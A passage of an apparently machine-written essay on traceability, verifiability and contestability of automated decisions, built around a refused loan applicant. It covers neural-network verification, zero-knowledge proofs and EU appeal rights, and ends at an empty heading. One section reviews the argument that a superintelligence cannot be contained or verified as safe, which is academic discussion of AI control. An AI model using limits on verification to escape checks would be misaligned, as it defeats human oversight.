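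*The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) describes traceability as a precondition for explainability but cites other work rather than arguing for it. There is a good argument that explaining a past decision requires traceability. To explain last year's refusal, the bank needs the applicant's file and the formula as they were on the day of the decision. If it has since raised the penalty to 10 points and kept no old versions, it will calculate 40 + 24 − 10 = 54 and explain a score she never received. Mittelstadt's requirement of traceability also concerns explanations after the event.

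Explanation does not always require stored records. Anyone can read a bank's loan formula and understand how it treats applicants in general, even if the bank has never recorded a decision. The bank could also use an applicant's file to explain a refusal when it makes the decision, and then delete everything.

People disagree partly because they count different things as an explanation. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three levels. A descriptive explanation lists each step the algorithm performed, as a log file does. A logical explanation gives the reason for each step. An argumentative explanation gives the ultimate reasons for the output, which must include both the data and the procedure. If a log counts as an explanation, then explanation requires some traceability by definition. But Kirat and colleagues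 add that usually only coding specialists can interpret the first level, so a log would rarely explain anything to the applicant.

Their requirement that an argumentative explanation include the data is more useful. *Process transparency*, from the documentation of the open-source machine-learning project PyKale, similarly states that fully understanding a loan decision requires information about the process, including the content of the applicant's data, as well as about the system's logic. An explanation that met this standard would show her that the file contained a missed payment, but it could omit which account the payment came from, and the account number exposes the mistake.

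In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) questions whether explaining each output should be the aim. He warns that explanations can be "just-so" stories that make a bad system seem credible. He would prefer policies that require companies to document their assumptions, choices and reasons for believing that a system is adequate for its purpose. Someone always decides to use a system, so those reasons should exist even if nobody understands its internals. In his example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. Anyone reviewing its design should reject the model, because good clothes do not make a borrower creditworthy.

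Such records help a regulator decide whether the bank should use its formula. They are less useful to the applicant the bank refused, who would learn why the bank trusted the formula in general but not what went wrong with her application. Kroll accepts a version of this limitation, since he does not regard an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity.

Event logs and provenance records can help her more. An engineer with the recorded input and the right version of the system can remove the missed payment, run the system again and see whether the decision changes. This works even on a neural network that nobody can interpret, but it gets much harder when the output depends on a combination of many features, because the engineer cannot try every combination. These records are therefore a fallback that can also provide a partial explanation.

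Explanation, in turn, does not guarantee traceability. The bank could publish its formula and send every applicant the calculation behind her score, yet keep no record of where its data came from. Traceability does not require explanation either, since a company can log the inputs, outputs and version of a model it does not understand. But explanation helps anyone who has records decide where to look. An investigator, or an officer hearing the applicant's appeal, can use the calculation to start with the entry from the card ending in 3307 instead of checking every line of the file.

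## Verifiability: checking a claim about a system

Verifiability is the capacity to check whether a claim is true, and the right method depends on what the claim is about. For example, the claim that the bank's event log records a missed payment is separate from the claim that the applicant missed that payment.

| What people check | Claim in the loan case | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| How a system behaves | Raising an applicant's income never lowers her score | Mathematical proof |
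| What a developer or operator did | The bank applied one formula to everyone in March | Audits, records and cryptographic proofs |
| Whether one output is correct | The bank was right to refuse this applicant | Checking the answer itself |

The bank could prove the claims about its formula and its conduct and still be wrong about this applicant.

### Proving how a neural network behaves

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, called its *specification*. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), engineers build a model of everything the system can do, state the requirement mathematically, and then apply a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

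A common requirement is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input never change the label. Suppose a classifier recognises a stop sign in a photograph, and an engineer wants to know whether it still would in different light. She could test a thousand levels of brightness, but there would always be others in between. Formal verification covers all of them by calculating with ranges. Let x be the change in brightness, from −1 to 1, and suppose a tiny network computes the margin by which "stop sign" beats the other labels:

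margin = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each ReLU here lies between 0 and 1, so the margin lies between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are inconclusive because a negative margin would mean a different label. They are also wider than necessary, because the two ReLUs can never both equal 1. The verifier therefore splits the range of x at 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is 0, and if x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is 0. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, which proves that the label never changes.

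A network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰ such cases, so practical verifiers need good bounds that let them avoid most of the splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed in July 2026. The best ones combined bounds with splitting, much as in the example. The benchmarks give an idea of the scale at which these tools work:

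| Benchmark | Network | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which issue turn advice to aircraft | Safety properties over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| VGGNET16 | An image classifier with 138 million parameters | The label survives small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |
| ViT | Vision transformers with two or three layers | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every colour value |
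| safeNLP | Text classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 units | The label is the same throughout a box drawn around rewordings of a sentence |

These are all far smaller than the leading language models, and the designers of the ViT benchmark made its networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The tools can fail even on small image classifiers. In one set of 60,000 robustness checks, the competition's eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, did not produce a result within 1,000 seconds in about 5% of cases. The networks had been specially trained to make proofs easier. One labelled 84% of its test images correctly, but only 66% had both a correct label and a proof of robustness.

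Verifiers are also software and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues found that the fourth-place tool gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

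None of these methods requires understanding why a network gives its answers. A verifier needs the network's weights, but only as numbers in a calculation, so it may be possible to prove that a network has a property even if nobody can interpret the network.

### Proving that more income never lowers the score

Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one input. A bank might instead want a guarantee for every possible applicant, for example that the score is *monotonic* in income, meaning that more income never lowers it. For the loan formula, the proof takes one line. If an applicant's income rises by d thousand and her missed payments stay the same, then

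new score − old score = 0.5 × d

which is never negative when d is positive.

A neural network may need a longer proof. Suppose the bank replaced its formula with this small network:

score = 0.5 × ReLU(income) − 0.7 × ReLU(income − 60)

The score rises by 0.5 points per thousand of income up to 60 thousand, then falls by 0.2 points per thousand. Someone who earns 60 thousand scores 30, and someone who earns 80 thousand scores 26. A bank that tested the network only on people with incomes below 60 thousand would not discover that the score falls at higher incomes.

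Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, find such problems without testing individual applicants. Their method has four steps:

1. Write the slope of the score as a sum of the contributions of whichever ReLUs are active.
2. Give each ReLU a variable that is 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not, with constraints that rule out combinations no applicant could produce.
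3. Use an optimiser to find the smallest possible slope.
4. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotonic. If it is negative, more income can lower somebody's score.

In the example, the smallest slope is −0.2. Without the constraints, an optimiser could activate only the second ReLU and return −0.7, even though anyone who earns more than 60 thousand activates both.

Liu and colleagues tried this on records from the lending platform Lending Club. They required the predicted risk of default never to rise with income, credit score or length of employment, and never to fall with past bankruptcies or the ratio of debt to income. They increased the penalty for violations during training until the network passed the check. The certified network predicted defaults with 65.2% accuracy, about the same as the best earlier monotonic method. They also found that plotting the effect of one feature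 at a time can miss violations, so it can't safely replace a proof. For one person, every such plot of a network trained on criminal records looked monotonic, but lowering several risk factors together raised the predicted risk.

The optimisation becomes impractical for networks with many ReLUs. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check two layers at a time, which can fail to certify a monotonic network. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) explains that some difficulty is unavoidable because checking monotonicity in ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. Roughly, one pair of applicants is enough to refute the property, and anyone can check that pair quickly, but no known method can quickly rule out every such pair for all networks. Wurm notes that regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, and considers it reasonable to use designs that are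 monotonic by construction, like the bank's original formula.

### Whether the specification is the right one

A proof establishes only what the specification states. The loan formula is provably monotonic in income, but it still rejected an applicant because of someone else's missed payment. A system that gave every applicant a score of 0 would also be monotonic.

It can be hard to state exactly what people want from a system. A bank might want its score not to depend on an applicant's sex. In its exact form, which Wurm calls non-interference, this requirement means that changing only the private information never changes the output. Wurm considers this the wrong specification for a trained model, since nearly any model will fail it by a margin too small to matter. The requirement can also be too weak, because a model that ignores sex but uses a job title held mostly by women would pass.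 Wurm shows that the more useful requirement, that the output should not depend *appreciably* on the private information, belongs to a harder class of problem.

The same difficulty arises with language. In the safeNLP benchmark, the designers reword a sentence several ways, convert each version into a list of numbers, and draw a box around the resulting points. A verifier can then prove that a classifier gives every point in the box the same label. But another rewording with the same meaning may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

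### Undecidability and systems built for checking

Some researchers argue that no progress in verification could establish the safety of a sufficiently general system. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) bases this argument on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted.

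Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that someone has a perfect harm checker, which correctly determines whether any program will harm people. They derive a contradiction as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops.
4. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

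Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others do not. The argument still attracts supporters, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem as part of its case.

The theorem rules out a method that works for *all* programs, but we may still be able to prove a claim about a particular program, such as the loan formula. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that engineers can build systems from a limited set of operations already proven to be aligned. They also want the design to guarantee that the system always stops. An ordinary ReLU network already stops,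 because it performs a fixed number of calculations, so checking it for monotonicity is hard but not undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, for example in train scheduling, but think a superintelligent machine could not be restricted in this way. To be of much use against problems such as epidemics and poverty, they say, it would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as input.

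Their objection is stronger against Melo and colleagues' proposal than against a more cautious checker. Alfonseca and colleagues require a checker that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A checker that blocked every program it could not prove safe would sometimes block harmless ones, but the theorem does not rule out such a checker. Neural network verifiers already return inconclusive results, which an engineer can treat as failures. A checker this cautious might block nearly everything useful, and the theorem does not settle whether it would. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume, for the sake of argument, that someone has defined harm precisely. For real systems, defining harm precisely may well be a greater obstacle than undecidability.

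### Checking what a developer claims

Proofs about a network are of little use to outsiders who cannot tell whether the company uses that network. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) call a developer's claim about its systems or its own conduct verifiable if people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true. "We treat applicants fairly" is too vague to assess this way. A company could instead claim that "we used version 7 of the formula for every application in March", which is specific enough to be proven false.

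They recommend ten ways to make such claims easier to check, in three groups:

- **Institutions:** third-party audits, exercises in which experts try to make a system fail, rewards for finding bias and safety problems, and shared reports of incidents.
- **Software:** audit trails, interpretability research and machine learning that protects private data.
- **Hardware:** secure hardware for machine learning, precise measurement of computing power, and more computing power for academic researchers.

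Interpretability is therefore only one of ten sources of evidence. An auditor checking the bank's claim about March would learn much more from the bank's logs, provided the bank had not altered them, than from an explanation of the formula.

### One rule for everyone, without revealing it

A bank may refuse to publish its formula because competitors could copy it or applicants could game it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues describe how an organisation could still show *procedural regularity*, meaning that it decided on a rule in advance and applied it to everybody. They argue that disclosing source code is often unnecessary, and often insufficient, for showing that a process is fair.

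Their approach combines two cryptographic tools. A *commitment* is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Before it considers any applications, the bank computes

c = H(rule, r)

where H is a hash function and r is a long random number, and publishes c. The bank cannot later substitute a harsher rule, because finding another rule and number with the same hash is practically impossible. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing likely formulas, hashing each one and comparing the result with c.

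A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a friend wants to convince her that they differ. She hides them behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. He then tells her whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After enough correct answers, she is convinced that the balls are different, but she never learns which one is red.

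For the refused applicant, the bank would prove that it knows a rule and a number r that satisfy two conditions:

H(rule, r) = c  and  rule(her file) = "refuse"

She can check the proof without learning that the rule deducts 8 points for a missed payment. Since everyone's proof refers to the same published c, she also knows that the bank did not use a special rule for her. If the bank publishes commitments to the applicants' files as well, an outsider can check all the decisions without reading anyone's file.

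The proof would still be valid with the false missed payment in her file, because it concerns the rule, not whether the data are true. It would also be valid if the rule were consistently unfair. The bank could prove other properties of its hidden rule, such as monotonicity in income, but someone would first have to decide which properties matter.

For machine learning models, the main obstacle is the computation that proofs require. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) could prove that an answer came from a committed language model with 13 billion parameters. Each proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes but took up to 15 minutes to produce. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) handles a wide range of models and was up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. At the reported speeds, proofs are more practical for spot checks than for every chatbot reply. A bank that rents a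 model over the internet could still use spot checks to detect that the supplier had quietly replaced it.

### Checking an answer without explaining the model

Some outputs can be checked without any information about the system that produced them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's core is a relatively small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof, or on how many earlier attempts failed.

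Outsiders can therefore confirm that a formal proof is valid without explaining the model or even having access to it. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), so mathematicians have to read those manuscripts in the usual way.

The specification can also be wrong here, because Lean checks the theorem as written in its own language, which may differ from the theorem in the manuscript. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who overlooks this could correctly prove a theorem that means something other than what they intended. A reader still has to compare the Lean statement with the one in the manuscript, but that is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

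A proof also explains why its theorem is true, though not why the model wrote that proof. This suggests that explaining the answer may help someone check it more than explaining the system would.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) make a similar argument in *In Search of Verifiability*. They claim that explanations improve the decisions people make with AI advice only to the extent that they help people verify that advice. Their standard is *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

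Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI states whether there is a way through, and its explanation is a highlighted path. A person can follow the path in seconds, accept the answer if the path is valid, and solve the maze herself if it is not. The check does not depend on how the AI found the path, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision. However, an invalid path does not prove that the maze has no way through, so the check can only confirm that there is one.

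Even a poor adviser can be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images with 80% accuracy, assisted by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always recognise when the AI is right, and otherwise decides for herself, her expected accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

They support their claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of these, they judge that the explanation did not enable verification. Of those 24, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the other three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence. In the remaining five, which included results on mazes and trivia questions, the explanation enabled verification and complementary performance followed.

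The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after their results were public, and the kind of explanation varied along with verifiability. In 17 of the 21 failures, the explanation showed which features most influenced the AI's output, while all five successes used written reasons or a highlighted path. The format may therefore partly explain the successes. However, written reasons failed in two other studies, and Fok and Weld point out that highlighted text lets a reader check where Einstein was born but not whether a film review is positive overall.

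Fok and Weld also propose a fairer test that keeps the task the same, in which people must decide which of three exits has the shortest route. In their paper, they conjecture that showing the path to the recommended exit will not produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest path to each of the three will.

Explanations can sometimes help by exposing an obvious mistake, even when they don't confirm an answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a cancer detector that highlights a mark outside the lung. Something similar may have happened with Bansal and colleagues' book reviews, where explanations helped people reject the AI's wrong answers. Fok and Weld expect such cases to be rare, because an AI can be wrong for plausible reasons or right for bad ones. Their claim does not cover other uses of explanations, such as debugging and audits.

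Lending is a difficult case for this approach because nobody can verify in advance whether an applicant will repay. A loan officer can still check the arithmetic behind a score and the entries in the applicant's file. Faithfulness matters here, unlike in the maze, because an unfaithful explanation could lead her to check the wrong entry.

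## Contestability: challenging a decision and having it changed

Finding the wrong entry in the applicant's file helps her only if someone then changes the decision. Contestability is affected people's ability to challenge a decision, have it reviewed, and have it changed if it is wrong. It differs from an officer's power to override the system because the person challenging the decision does not work at the bank and usually cannot see its software or records.

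### What a contestable system needs

The legal scholar Marco Almada proposed "contestability by design" in 2019. According to *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* (Maoro and Geierhos, 2025), he argued that challenging a decision afterwards does not always protect people well, so designers should provide for human intervention at every stage, including before a decision takes effect. Almada also suggested that a system should offer the person in charge several options, so that she has to choose one instead of just confirming a recommendation.

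Writing about medical diagnosis in 2020, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm listed four things that people need to know about before they can contest an AI system's output: the data and their source, possible bias, the system's performance, and how the organisation divides work and responsibility between the system and its staff. Information about the data would help the loan applicant most, since she could dispute the missed payment as soon as she learned which account it came from.

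Kars Alfrink and colleagues combined these and other proposals into a framework for systems that stay open to dispute throughout their life. The table applies the framework's five features and six practices, as Maoro and Geierhos describe them, to the loan case.

| Type | Requirement | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second system checks refusals before they go out |
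| Feature | Interactive control over decisions | The applicant can correct her data, and an officer can override the result |
| Feature | Explanations of system behaviour | The applicant receives the sum behind her score |
| Feature | Human review and intervention requests | She can ask a person to reconsider |
| Feature | Tools for scrutiny by applicants or third parties | The bank publishes the formula's purpose and error rates |
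| Practice | Safeguards set up in advance | The bank decides before launch who may appeal and who will respond |
| Practice | "Agonistic" development, in which people with opposing interests debate the design | Borrowers' groups argue about the 8-point penalty |
| Practice | Quality assurance during development | Engineers test the formula for errors and bias |
| Practice | Quality assurance after deployment | The bank looks for faults that recur in appeals |
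| Practice | Risk mitigation | Officers learn about the formula's weaknesses |
| Practice | Third-party oversight | A regulator inspects the system |

Explanation is only one of the eleven requirements. Alfrink and colleagues compiled the list from published work and did not test it, so it is better evidence of what researchers recommend than of which combination of requirements gets wrong decisions changed.

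### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. An explanation describes why the system made the decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision was right under a norm, such as a law, a lending policy or a principle of fairness. "The formula subtracted 8 points for a missed payment" explains the applicant's score. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to add something like "lenders may refuse people who have recently missed payments, and you missed one". She missed no payment, so this justification fails even though the explanation is true.

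Henin and Le Métayer built an interactive tool, Algocate, around this distinction and applied it to credit decisions. In the loan case, the exchange would go roughly as follows:

1. The system proposes to refuse the loan.
2. The applicant challenges the proposal by citing a norm, for example that a lender should not hold other people's debts against her.
3. The bank defends the refusal with evidence that it meets the norm, or revises it.
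4. They continue until they agree.

Norms are hard to state precisely enough for software to apply. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, object that the tool requires a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. A bank could probably write down that its data must be accurate, but it would find it much harder to rank that norm against, say, its duty to avoid risky lending.

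*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between explanations, which concern how a decision came about, and justifications, which are reasons to accept it. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that *justifiability*, an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct, serves contestability better than openness about its inner workings. This seems right for the applicant. The bank could reveal its formula without checking her file, but to show that the refusal was correct, it would have to show that she missed the payment.

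People may also disagree about which norms should count in a justification. The bank may regard 8 points as a fair penalty because it reduces losses, while the applicant may think nobody should lose a mortgage over one late bill. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) proposes that decision-makers appeal to "public reason", a democratic ideal of justifying rules by principles that people with different values could also accept. This would exclude justifications such as a manager's private dislike of renters, but reasonable people could still disagree about the 8 points.

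### The loan refusal as an appeal

Suppose the applicant decides to appeal. She needs six things.

| Step | What she needs | Does an explanation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To know that the bank has refused her, that software made the decision, and how and by when she can appeal | No |
| Reasons | The sum 40 + 24 − 8 = 56 and the threshold of 60 | Yes |
| Recorded data | The entry for a missed payment on a card ending in 3307, and its source | Only if it covers the data as well as the score |
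| A norm | A rule that the refusal breaks, such as the duty to use accurate data | No, though a justification would |
| A reviewer | Someone with the authority, time and evidence to reach a different result | No |
| A remedy | A new decision and a corrected file | No |

The steps depend on one another. Even with both the sum and the account number, the applicant will score 56 again if the appeals desk reruns the formula on the same file. And an officer who accepts her evidence but has no authority to reopen a refusal cannot change the decision.

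Both the bank and the credit bureau need to remove the false entry. Without it, her score is 64 and the bank can approve the loan. But if the credit bureau keeps the entry on her file, the next lender may refuse her for the same reason, and she will have to challenge that decision too.

### Counterfactual explanations as grounds of appeal

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the method in a paper that first appeared in 2017. They wanted to help people understand decisions, contest them and find out what to do differently, without requiring companies to reveal how their models work.

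Many possible changes would have got the applicant her loan, so the method looks for one that is close to her actual file. To compare changes in different features, Wachter and colleagues divide each one by how much that feature typically varies between people. Suppose the typical variation among the bank's applicants is 12 thousand for income and half a payment for missed payments:

distance = |change in income| / 12 + |change in missed payments| / 0.5

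An extra 8 thousand of income gives a distance of 8/12, or about 0.67. Removing the missed payment gives a distance of 1/0.5, or 2. The method would return the income change because its distance is smaller, and the bank would write, "You would have been approved with an income of 56 thousand." This sentence is true and useful to someone who wants to reapply next year, but it does not mention the missed payment.

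Some developers make this outcome more likely by excluding changes that people cannot make. An adviser would sensibly leave out a missed payment, for example, because the applicant cannot go back and pay last year's bill on time. Here advice and appeal conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues call the aim of such advice *recourse*, which assumes that the decision was right and shows the person how to get a different one. Contestability allows that the decision may have been wrong. An applicant seeking recourse needs to know which features she can change, but to appeal she needs to know which features the bank got wrong.

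Freiesleben and colleagues make the idea of a wrong decision precise by comparing three decisions:

- The *normatively correct* decision approves exactly those people who would repay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision approves a person if p(x) > τ. Here x stands for her true features, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features will repay, and τ is the threshold set by the lender's tolerance for risk.
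- The *actual* decision approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the lender's model and x̃ is the data in her file.

The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the model is wrong (p̂ differs from p) or because the data are wrong (x̃ differs from x). The loan refusal is an example of the second problem, because x̃ includes a missed payment and x does not.

They then ask what common explanations can establish when combined with sensible expectations, such as that nearly identical applicants should get the same result. If a counterfactual explanation shows that a tiny difference would have changed the decision, something may be wrong, but the error could be approving the similar applicant rather than refusing this one. A local approximation such as LIME might show an applicant that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That suggests a flaw in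 the model somewhere near her case, but it does not show that she should have got the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- **Incorrect feature values:** the file contains a mistake, and correcting it would change the result.
- **Predictive multiplicity:** other models with equally good support disagree about this person.
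- **Neglected overruling evidence:** the lender ignored something that would have changed its mind, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

The first fits the loan case exactly. The second is more debatable, because a bank could reply that disagreement between good models shows that the applicant is a borderline case, not that it should approve her. The bank would also have to train the other models, since she cannot. None of the three challenges the lender's own norms, so they do not help someone who thinks the 8-point penalty is unfair even when the missed payment is real.

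### What European law gives the applicant

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. In these two cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision covered by Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore cannot always avoid the article by having someone else calculate the score.

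Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether the GDPR creates a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed. Much of the disagreement concerns Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

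The Court addressed that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

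The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. In the loan case, the bank might think it had complied by telling the applicant that an extra 8 thousand of income would have changed the result. She could reply that the Court linked the right to an explanation with the right to contest, and that this explanation does not help her contest the decision because it omits the decisive entry. Her reply seems persuasive, but the Court did not settle the question.

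Less well-known rights may help her more. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her data and any available information about their source, and Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the evidence they need for a successful challenge.

| Provision | What it gives the applicant | What it leaves out |
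|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | Her data, their source and, for automated decisions, the logic involved | Any duty to change the decision |
| GDPR Article 16 | Correction of inaccurate data | A new decision about the loan |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Human intervention and the right to contest | An express right to reasons, and most decisions in which a person plays a real part |
| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Review by a person, or a new decision |

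Article 86 of the EU AI Act, whose starting date is unclear, is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it covers decisions a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. A bank therefore cannot avoid it by having an officer sign every refusal. But Article 86 is narrower in that it gives only a right to an explanation, and only where EU law does not already provide one. An applicant who wants to appeal must use another law or procedure.

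The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have to apply from 20 November 2026, may give loan applicants a way to challenge a decision. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, consumers can ask for an explanation, express their view and request a review of the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation but not to a review.

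American law has put more weight on giving reasons. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used to interpret this to mean that a lender could not use its model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a refusal. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains. Even under such laws, people may be told accurately which factors mattered and still have no way to use that information to challenge the decision or get an error corrected, a problem the same work credits Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale with identifying.

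### Evidence from interviews and experiments

Schmude and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation from several disciplines about explainability and contestability in the public sector. Based on the interviews, they separated *descriptive* explainability, which concerns how a system works, from *normative* explainability, which concerns whether its use and decisions are justified. They also distinguished judicial from non-judicial ways of contesting a decision, and individual from collective action.

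The last distinction would matter if the credit bureau had mixed up many people's files. Each applicant might think her case was a one-off mistake, and few would go to court over it. A consumer group that collected their complaints could discover that the bureau searches only by name and date of birth, and could demand a better search instead of individual corrections. The study had only 14 participants, so it is useful for drawing such distinctions but cannot show how well any form of contestation works.

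In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 participants to judge a loan approval process, and varied whether it included explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest the decision. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and the chance to contest the decision made them rate the procedure as fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. Both kinds of fairness contributed to how fair people found the process overall, and neither changed how much the other mattered.

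An appeal does not always have this effect. In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues compared several designs for appealing a social media platform's decisions, and none made people see the system as fairer or more accountable than they did with no appeal. It is hard to tell why the two experiments had different results, because they differ in setting and design. One possible reason is that people expect more from a bank's appeals desk than from a platform's.

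Both experiments measured perceptions, which could mislead a bank that wanted to know whether its appeals worked. Applicants might rate a procedure highly even if its reviewers never changed a decision. To measure contestability itself, the bank would have to look at outcomes, for example by counting how many times its reviewers reversed a refusal based on false data.

### Contestability and answerability

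A right to challenge a decision is of little use if nobody has to respond. Liu (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, therefore separates contestability, which determines who may raise a challenge, from *answerability*, which determines who must respond to it and how. Answerability has five elements:

- **Standing:** who may raise a concern.
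- **Addressee:** which named person or body must respond.
- **Reason-giving:** what reasons and evidence they owe.
- **Temporal trigger:** what event reopens the matter, and when.
- **Revision pathway:** what they can change as a result.

Liu's main example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reported accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but an independent test at one medical centre found 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and issued alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Publishing these findings did not oblige the manufacturer or any hospital to respond by a certain date, although the manufacturer later replaced the model.

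Liu concludes that a system can be fully contestable without being answerable. Whether that is true depends partly on the definition of contestability, which Liu uses to mean only that people can challenge a decision. If it also includes review and, where necessary, a changed decision, as it does for the loan applicant, then a system is contestable only if somebody is obliged to respond.

The more original part of the argument concerns problems that nobody has complained about. A patient in septic shock cannot challenge a missing alert, and a refused applicant who receives only the letter about her income has no reason to appeal. If the credit bureau discovered that it had confused 200 people with someone else, a system of appeals would lead the bank to reconsider only the few who complained. Liu's proposal would require a named department to reconsider all 200 once the error was discovered.

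In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) find that most accounts of accountability centre on answerability. They argue that transparency and explainability have little practical effect unless someone is accountable for failing to provide them. The bank's duty to explain its refusals would therefore achieve little if nobody could hold the bank accountable for a false or empty explanation.

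Liu admits that the proposal is untested and could be expensive. If the triggers are too sensitive, staff will spend their time documenting trivial concerns, and small hospitals may not be able to afford the monitoring.

### Whether an appeal needs reasons

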